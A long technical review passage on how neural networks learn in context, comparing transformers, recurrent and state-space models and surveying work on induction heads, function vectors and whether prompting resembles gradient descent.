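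Chan and colleagues wanted to know whether the data or the transformer was responsible for in-context learning. Their prompts consisted of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a character to label. During training, each of 1,600 characters always had the same label, so a network could memorise the labels instead of using the prompt. In 90% of the training prompts, the queried character appeared three times among the examples. The test used two new characters, randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1, so memorised labels were useless.

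The transformer learned to use the examples. LSTMs and plain recurrent networks with the same depth, width and number of weights never did better than guessing, even after a thorough search for good training settings. The transformer also failed on training data with the wrong properties, for example when characters did not recur within a prompt.

By contrast, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) had found in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that an LSTM could outperform a larger transformer. They trained networks on artificial text generated from five hidden sets of rules, then tested whether the networks could continue a series of examples. With a vocabulary of 50 symbols, an LSTM with 28 million weights reached 95.8% accuracy, while a transformer with 115 million reached 84.7%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did well because it resembles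 the process that generated the text.

In the artificial text task, the network only has to identify from the examples which of five familiar sets of rules is in use, and a short list of numbers can hold this information. In the character task, it has to store new pairs of images and labels and retrieve the right one. It also has to learn to do this when it could memorise instead.

*Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) compared 13 network designs on the same tasks. All 13 learned the easiest versions of three tasks in context, but their results differed more as the tasks got harder. The table shows some of the results for the hardest recall task and for regression with 20 numbers per input, each with 31 examples. In the recall task, the prompt pairs up symbols, and the network has to give the partner of the last one. The best possible score is about 80%,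 because the last symbol has not always appeared earlier in the prompt. The regression error is scaled so that always answering zero gives 1.

| Network | Products of inputs when mixing tokens | Recall, best run | Recall, average run | Regression error, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | None | 40% | 11% | 0.40 |
| LSTM | Gates | 74% | 16% | 0.22 |
| GRU | Gates | 71% | 24% | 0.25 |
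| S4 | None | 64% | 48% | 0.26 |
| Mamba | Matrix products | 80% | 80% | 0.0015 |
| RetNet | Matrix products | 79% | 80% | 0.001 |
| Transformer (Llama 2 design) | Matrix products | 80% | 80% | 0.0005 |

S4 and Mamba are state-space models, recurrent networks that update their state linearly. S4 (2021) uses the same update for every input, while Mamba (2023) computes parts of the update from the current token. RetNet (2023) is a form of linear attention in which the influence of older tokens gradually decays.

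The table appears to support Hagiwara. The three networks with matrix products are almost perfect at regression, and the others are far behind. The plain recurrent network has an error of 0.40, the same as one gradient step at this length. S4 has no products in its recurrence but does about as well at regression as the LSTM and the GRU, so gates alone gained little. The best runs are also much better than the average ones. An LSTM can learn the recall task fairly well but rarely does, and Lee and colleagues found the good results of the older networks hard to reproduce.

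They also repeated the experiment with handwritten characters. In their best runs, LSTMs and even plain recurrent networks learned to use the examples, contrary to what Chan and colleagues had found. Lee and colleagues attributed this to luck in their search over training settings, since the same networks failed on average. More surprisingly, RetNet learned to use the examples in only 2 of 108 training runs and memorised in the rest, although it multiplies keys, values and queries as linear attention does and had excelled at regression.

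Two convolutional designs offer a closer comparison. One mixes neighbouring tokens in fixed proportions, while the other computes the proportions from the current token, so it multiplies inputs. Of the 13 designs, only the fixed version never learned the character task. But on the hardest regression task, both versions had errors of about 0.7 with 127 examples, perhaps because a convolution mixes only nearby tokens.

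The ranking also depends on the length of the prompt. None of the networks was trained on prompts with more than 31 examples. On prompts with 127, the GRU's regression error fell to 0.08, while the transformer's rose to 0.93.

### Forgetting in state-space models

Mamba and its relatives are attractive because their state stays the same size however long the prompt is, while a transformer has to keep the keys and values of every token. They do well on many artificial tasks, but large pre-trained versions are still weaker than transformers at finding information in a prompt. The survey in Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), *On the Importance of Gating*, mentions recent language models that combine such layers with attention for this reason. (Two of its authors, Tong and Pehlevan, ran the earlier experiments with Mixers.)

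The usual explanation is that the state is too small. Tong and colleagues show that there is another cause, which lies in how the models forget. They analyse linear attention with decay,

$$W_t = \rho\,W_{t-1} + v_tk_t^\top,$$

where $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. A small $\rho$ means strong decay, which they call strong gating. This kind of gate fades old information and is not needed to multiply keys by values.

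Their task resembles the one with handwritten characters. There are $P$ fixed points, each with a usual label, but in each prompt every label is reversed with probability $\epsilon$. The query repeats one of the points, and the network must give the label shown in the prompt. A network that memorises the usual labels is right with probability $1-\epsilon$, and to do better it must use the labels in the prompt.

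Whether the network starts by looking or by memorising depends on $\alpha$, the fraction of the relevant example that is left in the state when the query arrives. Looking up labels relies on one weight that serves all the points, and every prompt helps to train it, though with a signal weakened by the factor $\alpha$. Memorising uses separate information for each point, which improves only when the query is that point. The tipping point is at about

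$$\alpha^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-2\epsilon}{P}}.$$

With 800 points and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about 0.03. If the state keeps 95% of its content at each step, what remains of an example 68 tokens before the query is below this level, and the network starts by memorising. The formula also fits Chan and colleagues' finding that their transformers learned better in context when there were more different characters to memorise.

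Looking up eventually takes over from memorisation. In a simplified model of training, the time this takes is proportional to $1/(\alpha \log(1/\alpha))$, so reducing $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes it about 50 times as long. In practice, it can take longer than the training run. In one experiment, the prompts contained up to 512 keys and values of eight tokens each, and one value token in ten was changed at random. Memorising the usual values gives an accuracy of $0.9^8$, or 43%. Networks that started with strong decay stayed at about this level throughout training, while those that started with weak decay reached nearly 100%.

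This comparison tests Hagiwara's argument more cleanly than one between an LSTM and a transformer, because all the networks in the experiment multiply the same quantities and have a state of the same size. Only the initial strength of the decay differs, and it determines whether they learn in context within the time available. Built-in matrix products are therefore not sufficient for a network to learn in context within that time.

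Weak decay has a cost in long prompts, because every irrelevant example adds some noise to the state. With keys of $d$ random numbers, no decay and $\ell - 1$ irrelevant examples, the error rate is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell-1}}\right),$$

with the same $\Phi$ as in GELU. For $d = 64$, this is 16% with 64 irrelevant examples and 46% with 6,400, close to guessing. Strong decay removes the noise, but then the network can find only recent examples.

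Tong and colleagues also tested Mamba models with 1.5 billion weights on a more practical task, choosing a suitable software tool from a list in the prompt. They changed the decay after pre-training, then trained the models further on tool use. Weaker decay made the models moderately more accurate and less likely to call tools that were not on the list. It did not noticeably affect how well they handled lists longer than those in training. All the Mamba models did better on these longer lists than a transformer of similar size.

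Some newer networks are called attention-free but still multiply input matrices, so the label is a poor guide to whether a network does this. For example, *Don't Pay Attention* (Hammoud and Acharya, 2025) presents Avey, a language model that the paper describes as free of attention and recurrence. One of Avey's layers computes a matrix of similarities between tokens, scales it with weights and multiplies it by the tokens themselves.

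### Memory and scale

The older networks also differ from transformers in memory, and the effect of this is hard to separate from that of multiplication. Linear attention can store all 16,384 pairwise products of two lists of 128 numbers in its state, while the largest LSTMs that Lee and colleagues used for regression had 128 memory cells per layer. The textbook method for regression with 20 numbers per input stores $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$, which together have 230 different entries. An LSTM might need fewer numbers, or spread them over several layers, but its gates compute products without adding much space to store them.

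Linear attention can retrieve values exactly from a sum of products only if the keys are orthogonal (each pair has a dot product of zero), and there can be at most 20 orthogonal keys of 20 numbers each. Softmax attention avoids this limit by storing every token's key and value separately, so its memory grows with the prompt.

Finally, the older networks were never trained at the same scale. The LSTMs in these comparisons had at most about 33 million weights, while the largest GPT-3 has 175 billion. An LSTM must also process tokens one after another, which makes training on large amounts of text slow. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once. We therefore can't infer much from GPT-3's success about how well an LSTM of the same size would learn from examples after the same training. Networks could already multiply inputs in 1991, but training one as large as GPT-3 on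 as much text became practical only with designs that dropped the recurrence.

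## Is it multiplication or selection that matters?

Disabling one part of a modern transformer at a time is a cleaner test than comparing transformers with older networks. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) did this with the design of Llama, Meta's family of language models, in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* Llama's feed-forward layers are gated, so it multiplies inputs both in the gates and in attention.

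The experiments compared the standard model with three variants. In Frozen-QK, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ keep their random initial values while everything else is trained. Frozen-MLP freezes the feed-forward layers in the same way. MixiT, short for "mixing transformer", replaces the attention proportions with a table of random numbers that is the same for every prompt and is never trained. This is fixed mixing, as in a Mixer, except that the proportions are random instead of learned.

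Two of their tasks require finding something in the prompt. In the retrieval task, the prompt lists up to 30 pairs of symbols and then repeats the first symbol of one pair. For the prompt "143 52, 200 17, 231 8, 200", the right answer is 17. The k-hop task chains several such steps. The last letter of "adcada" is a. The previous a is followed by d, and the d before that one is followed by c, so the answer after two hops is c.

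| Task | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| k-hop | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 90.55% | – | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Log perplexity, Wikipedia text | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Log perplexity, web text | 3.05 | – | 3.16 | 4.08 |

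Log perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The standard model's log perplexity on web text is 3.05, which means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 21 equally likely tokens, since $e^{3.05} \approx 21$. The equivalent number is 24 for Frozen-QK and 59 for MixiT.

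MixiT's 11% accuracy in retrieval is no better than guessing. A network that picks one of the listed values at random would be right about 13% of the time, averaged over prompts with 1 to 30 pairs.

Frozen-QK does so much better because its scores still depend on the prompt. Even if $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are random, the score for two tokens $x_i$ and $x_j$ is $x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$, a product of their contents. Training can adjust the tokens' lists of numbers and the earlier layers until the random matrices give useful scores. Dong and colleagues prove that a single layer of this kind, with enough heads and a feed-forward layer, can approximate any continuous function of the tokens so far on a bounded range. They also find that Frozen-QK develops induction heads, the matching mechanism described below.

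### Why random mixing fails at retrieval

MixiT can still multiply features that came from different tokens. After mixing, the last token's row is a sum $m_1x_1 + m_2x_2 + \dots$ over the tokens so far, and a gate that multiplies two weighted sums of this row gives products for every pair of tokens. MixiT adds ten-digit numbers perfectly, so information evidently passes between tokens. But in an addition problem each digit is always in the same position, whereas in retrieval the matching pair can be anywhere in the list.

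So a network can multiply inputs together and still fail to learn from its prompt. This suggests that selection, meaning mixing in proportions that depend on the prompt, matters more than multiplication itself.

However, the experiment removed learned mixing along with selection. A network with gates and suitable fixed proportions could solve the retrieval task in two layers. In the first layer, each token receives a copy of the token before it, so every value is in the same row as its key, and the gates multiply the two. The second layer adds up these products over the whole prompt, and its gates multiply the sum by the query. With the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and the values 5 and 7, the sum is

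$$5 \cdot (1, 0) + 7 \cdot (0, 1) = (5, 7),$$

and multiplying it by the query $(0, 1)$ gives 7. The result is linear self-attention, reached in much the same way as in the gated recurrent networks of Zucchet and colleagues, although no mixing proportion depends on the prompt.

The network wouldn't have to be larger, either. The task has about 129 possible keys, and seven binary digits can represent its 127 possible values, so each row needs about 900 products, or 1,800 gated units at two per product. The MixiT network that did best at retrieval had two layers with 4,096 units each. It probably failed because its mixing was random, or because training could not find a solution that suited the random mixing.

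Dong and colleagues argue that MixiT cannot represent an induction head because its mixing is linear. This is true of the mixing step alone, but the gates that follow it are nonlinear. MixiT also differs from the standard model in two smaller ways. It learns a separate list of numbers for each position, because Llama's usual method of encoding positions needs queries and keys, which MixiT lacks. Its mixing table is also the identity matrix plus small random numbers, so each token mostly keeps its own content and receives only a little from the others. Using more heads, each with its own random table, helped on some tasks. For example, accuracy at checking whether parentheses balance rose from 78% with 4 heads to 92% with 256.

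A more basic difficulty is that selection is itself a kind of multiplication. A network selects a token by multiplying its content by a number close to 1 and the content of all the others by numbers close to 0, and these numbers depend on the prompt. Attention therefore multiplies inputs twice, first queries by keys to get the scores and then the resulting proportions by the values. Selection always involves multiplying inputs, although MixiT multiplies them without selecting. It is more useful to ask which products a model relies on when it learns from examples.

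### Looking up the answer

The best-known explanation of in-context learning in pretrained language models is the induction head, which completes repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the prompt and A appears again, the head predicts B. Researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2022 that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) show how the weights of a trained transformer implement the mechanism. Each prompt lists items, each followed by its label, and ends with one of those items, whose label the network has to give. The transformer has two attention layers. It has no feed-forward layers because the task does not need them. In the first layer, each label attends to the position before it and copies the item from there. In the second layer, the final item (the query)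 attends to any label whose copied item matches it, and the network outputs that label.

They prove that if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, only 19 numbers can change during training in a simplified version of this network, however large it is. Three of the 19 are enough for the induction head. One makes each label attend to its item, one scales the match and one scales the output.

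The first step goes by position, so fixed mixing could do it. The second needs a product of inputs, because the score for an item $a_i$ and the query $a_q$ is

$$\beta\, a_q^\top a_i,$$

where $\beta$ is the only weight. Suppose that each item is a list of 64 random numbers with mean zero and variance 1. The dot product of an item with itself is then around 64, and with a different item it is usually between $-16$ and 16. With $\beta = 0.1$, the score is around 6.4 for the matching item and close to zero for the others, so among 31 labels the right one gets over 90% of the attention.

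An induction head in this strict sense needs an exact repetition, which most prompts with examples don't contain. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced what happens when the query is new. They studied three pretrained models with three to four billion weights, from the Qwen, SmolLM and Llama families. Their prompts list up to twelve short sentences with arbitrary labels, for example "foo" after pleasant experiences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and end with a sentence to label. The models can't have memorised what "foo" means here, because the labels are arbitrary.

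In their account, the model builds a table in the prompt. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence, such as "unpleasant", into the row of the label that follows it. In the upper layers, about ninety "reader" heads compare the class of the new sentence with the classes stored at the labels and copy the labels whose classes match. They work like induction heads, but match meaning instead of identical tokens.

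To test this, Gao and Gao ran pairs of prompts that differed in a single respect and copied intermediate results from one run into the other. They measured the change in the log ratio of the right label's probability to the wrong label's. In Qwen, replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered this log ratio by 2.87. A different sentence of the same class changed it by only 0.08, so the wording hardly matters. When they left the prompt alone and copied over only the keys at the label tokens in the reader layers, the log ratio fell by 2.35, which shows that the keys hold the class. Exchanging the two labels worked mainly through the values, so the values hold the label.

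This mechanism requires multiplying inputs together. A reader selects among the examples by multiplying a query computed from the new sentence by a key computed from each example. This gives each example a score, and the proportions that result from the scores multiply the labels' values.

When one example changed class in a prompt whose labels were rare words, only 60% of the effect on Qwen's answer passed through the twenty readers that Gao and Gao tested. The model also has a gate in a different sense, a signal that some label has occurred more than once, which draws the readers' attention away from the start of the prompt. If no label repeats, the readers attend mostly to the first token and copy nothing useful. About two dozen other heads counteract the readers' tendency to favour the most recent label.

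The circuit covers a narrow kind of in-context learning. Most of the prompts have two classes, and the largest model has eight billion weights. Even for these prompts, the circuit explains only part of the model's behavior when the labels are meaningful words. With "animal" and "food" as labels, about half of the model's preference followed the examples. The other half followed the meaning of the words and did not come from the circuit.

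### Recognising the task

If a model has already learned a task, the examples only need to identify it. Researchers found in 2023 that certain attention heads produce a function vector, a list of numbers that compactly represents the task. Adding this vector to the model's intermediate results makes the model perform the task even without useful examples.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find induction heads, they gave the models a sequence of random tokens twice in a row and measured how much each head attended to the token after the current token's earlier copy. To find function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on a task, inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much more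 probable the right answer became.

The top 2% of heads by each measure were mostly different, and in seven of the 12 models they did not overlap at all. But the two scores were correlated, so removing many induction heads also removed heads that carried function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test while keeping the top heads of the other kind. On prompts with ten examples, removing pure induction heads from models with more than a billion weights lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing pure function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally.

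Earlier studies found that induction heads matter, but they instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads did matter more than function-vector heads in most of the models.

In training snapshots of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, may help the model learn the more complex one.

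These results need not contradict the circuit of Gao and Gao, because the induction score tests only for exact repetition. A head that matches sentences by class could score low on random tokens and still look up its answer in the prompt. The tasks also differ. A language model has already learned many of those that Yin and Steinhardt used, such as translating a word or giving its opposite, but nothing in its training links "foo" to a pleasant evening.

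Multiplying inputs matters less in the function-vector account. The vector is an average over many prompts, so it is the same for every query. When Yin and Steinhardt added it about a third of the way through the layers, it restored most of the lost accuracy in most of the models. The later layers must combine the vector with the query. When the model is choosing among familiar tasks, the vector can act as a set of switches, so ReLU layers are enough. Like all attention heads, the heads that produce the vector use query-key products, but it is unclear whether they need them, since averaging over the examples might be enough.

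A smaller model does work this way. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences of ten symbols. Each training sequence was generated from one of a fixed set of tables, which give the probability of each symbol given the one before it. With many tables, the network learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, using a form of induction head. With few tables, it memorised them and used the sequence to identify which one applied.

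In recognition, the first attention layer looked at the previous symbol, and a feed-forward layer encoded the pair. The second attention layer spread its attention broadly over the sequence, in effect averaging it, and the last feed-forward layer used this average and the current symbol to retrieve the right probabilities. None of these steps matches symbols by content or needs mixing proportions that depend on the prompt, so fixed mixing could replace the attention.

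Gibson and colleagues also use a simplified model to show that the same design can sometimes handle tables it was not trained on. So a trained transformer may be capable of selection but not use it, even for in-context learning.

### Context as a change to the weights

A third account describes the effect of a prompt without analysing individual attention heads. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that one can remove the examples from a prompt and get exactly the same output by changing the weights of the feed-forward layer.

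Let $a$ be the list of numbers that attention passes to the feed-forward layer for the query alone, and $a'$ the list it passes when the examples are present. Both are columns here. If $W$ is the layer's first weight matrix, the required change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2},$$

where $\|a\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $a$. With

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad a = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix}, \quad a' = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{bmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix}.$$

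The original weights $W$ turn $a'$ into $(2, 5)$, and the changed weights $W + \Delta W$ turn $a$ into $(2, 5)$. The second row of $\Delta W$ is twice the first, so $\Delta W$ has rank one. Of all the changes to $W$ that give this result, $\Delta W$ has the smallest sum of squared entries.

Dherin and colleagues point out that the network never computes $\Delta W$. They offer the formula as an equivalent description. It also holds for whole transformers with skip connections if one changes the constants as well as the weights. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

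The formula multiplies two lists that both depend on the prompt, but the network doesn't perform this multiplication. When $\Delta W$ acts on $a$, $a^\top a$ cancels with $\|a\|^2$, leaving only $W(a' - a)$. Whether the network multiplies inputs therefore depends on how it computes $a' - a$. This difference is a sum of three-factor products of values, keys and the query in linear self-attention, and a weighted sum of the examples with fixed mixing.

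For the same reason, the theorem cannot explain why some networks learn in context and others do not. It holds for recurrent networks as well as attention, for untrained networks, and for prompts without examples. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this and look for the difference in how the weight change develops as the prompt gets longer. In their regression experiments, the weight change settled with attention but kept fluctuating with a recurrent layer of comparable size. They think this is why recurrent networks learn less well in context, but the fluctuation may be just another symptom of poor learning.

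They also write the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, but note that one can write *any* sequence of changes this way by choosing a suitable error function for each step. The description is informative only when the error function measures performance on the task. This is the case for linear self-attention with particular weights, where the change is one gradient step on the squared error.

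### Tests for gradient descent in language models

Whether pretrained language models perform gradient descent on their examples is a separate question from whether a transformer can. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued that pretrained models do. They started from the similarity between linear attention and a layer after a gradient step, then compared showing a model examples in the prompt with fine-tuning it on the same examples, which changes its weights through further training. The two had similar effects on real language tasks.

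Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* and found two problems with it. One was in the similarity measure, which compares how the examples change each attention layer's output with how fine-tuning changes it. A similarity of 1 means the two changes have the same direction. The original measure rescales the outputs to the same length before subtracting them, so two unrelated random changes can get a similarity of 0.25 when it should be 0. Without the rescaling, the average similarity over six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

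The other problem was the lack of a suitable baseline. Deutch and colleagues applied the same measure to models with random weights, which cannot learn in context. Overall, these models scored slightly higher than the trained one. On a second measure, which compares changes in the attention scores, the trained model did clearly better on one of five datasets and was within about 0.1 of the untrained models on the other four.

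Deutch and colleagues also give a reason why the two processes should differ. When a model processes a prompt, what happens in a layer depends only on the layers before it, whereas in fine-tuning the change to a layer's weights also depends on the layers after it, because the error comes from the end of the network. They tried a form of gradient descent that updates each layer separately, using a prediction made from that layer's own output. The average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 on the first measure and from 0.267 to 0.336 on the second, still far from a match.

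*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) also objects to the evidence from small networks. Akyürek, von Oswald and their colleagues trained transformers on the same kind of task they then tested, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text. The hand-constructed weights also differ from real ones. For a model of LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed $W_Q$ and $W_K$ would be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

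The objection about zeros is weaker than the one about training. Multiplying both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by the same rotation matrix doesn't change any attention score, since the rotation cancels in $W_Q W_K^\top$. But it can turn a matrix of mostly zeros into one with hardly any.

Shen and colleagues also compared behaviour directly, using LLaMA with seven billion weights. Gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, but the model's answers changed considerably when the same examples were reordered. This rules out the simplest form of gradient descent, but not updates on one example at a time, which depend on order. For example, with a step size of 0.2, the slightly contradictory examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$ lead to $w = 0.88$ in this order and 1.04 in the other. Shen and colleagues also tested fine-tuning methods that depend on order, and found them much less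 sensitive to it than the model was to the order of examples in its prompt.

The model also learned less from fine-tuning on examples than from seeing the same examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning on eight examples, it sorted news articles by topic with 42% accuracy. It needed 512 examples to reach 69%, which the paper describes as comparable to its accuracy with a few examples in the prompt. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between fine-tuning and prompting than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders.

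These results make it unlikely that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the model. They are less informative about Akyürek and von Oswald's idea that the model trains a small internal model, such as a linear rule, while its own weights stay fixed. Shen and colleagues tried to cover this case by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer. But they could not check everywhere such an internal model might be, and concluded that the question remains open.

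More recent work has not settled the question either. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, study prompts that contain a model's own earlier answers and their scores. They prove that attention with particular weights can combine the answers in proportion to their scores, much as a standard reinforcement learning method would, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. Combining them this way again requires multiplying inputs, since the answers and scores both come from the prompt.

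The circuit of Gao and Gao is a lookup, and they see nothing in it that resembles a gradient update. But the two are hard to tell apart after a single step, because one gradient step from $w = 0$ gives the same prediction as a lookup that weights each stored answer $y_i$ by how well its key $x_i$ matches the query $u$. They differ at the second step, when gradient descent subtracts what the first step explained and fits the remainder. To show convincingly that a language model performs gradient descent, researchers would have to find this correction, and the labelling circuit doesn't contain it. A language model might still use something closer to gradient descent for tasks in which the answer varies continuously, such as regression.

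### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The experiment of Dong and colleagues would say more about Hagiwara's hypothesis if MixiT could learn its mixing proportions. A full comparison needs four language models, trained on the same text with the same amount of computation:

| | Ungated feed-forward layers | Gated feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned fixed mixing | No built-in products of inputs | Products, but no selection |
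| Attention | Selection by query-key products | Selection and further products |

If in-context learning needs built-in products of any kind, adding gates should help the fixed-mixing models a lot and the attention models only a little. If it needs selection, the attention models should do well and the fixed-mixing models badly, with or without gates. If MixiT failed only because its mixing was random, the model with gates and learned fixed mixing should do nearly as well as the attention models.

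For a fair comparison, one would have to remove layer normalisation from all four models or replace it with fixed scaling, because it can do some of what gates do. The models should also receive the same positional information. It would be worth trying a mixing table whose entries depend only on the distance between two tokens, as well as one with separate entries for every pair of positions. With only the latter, fixed mixing might fail simply because it has to learn the same pattern again at every position.

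Even then, results from the four models could not separate the effect of selection from that of matching queries with keys, because attention does both. A fifth model could select without comparing tokens by computing its mixing proportions from the current token alone, as one of the convolutional designs tested by Lee and colleagues does. If it learned as well as attention does, matching queries with keys would not matter much.

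The choice of test matters too, since the measures that Yin and Steinhardt compared led to opposite conclusions about induction heads. Perplexity alone would not be enough. The tests should include both familiar tasks, such as translating single words, and tasks with arbitrary labels, and should vary the number and position of the examples. If familiar tasks require only an average over the examples, as in the small transformers of Gibson and colleagues, fixed mixing should be enough for them. The circuit of Gao and Gao suggests that fixed mixing would do poorly on arbitrary labels, unless gates make it possible to build the same lookup in another way.

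Training would have to be long enough for these abilities to develop. Dong and colleagues trained their language models for 40,000 steps on 256-token passages. In the Pythia models, function-vector heads were still getting stronger at the end of 143,000 steps.
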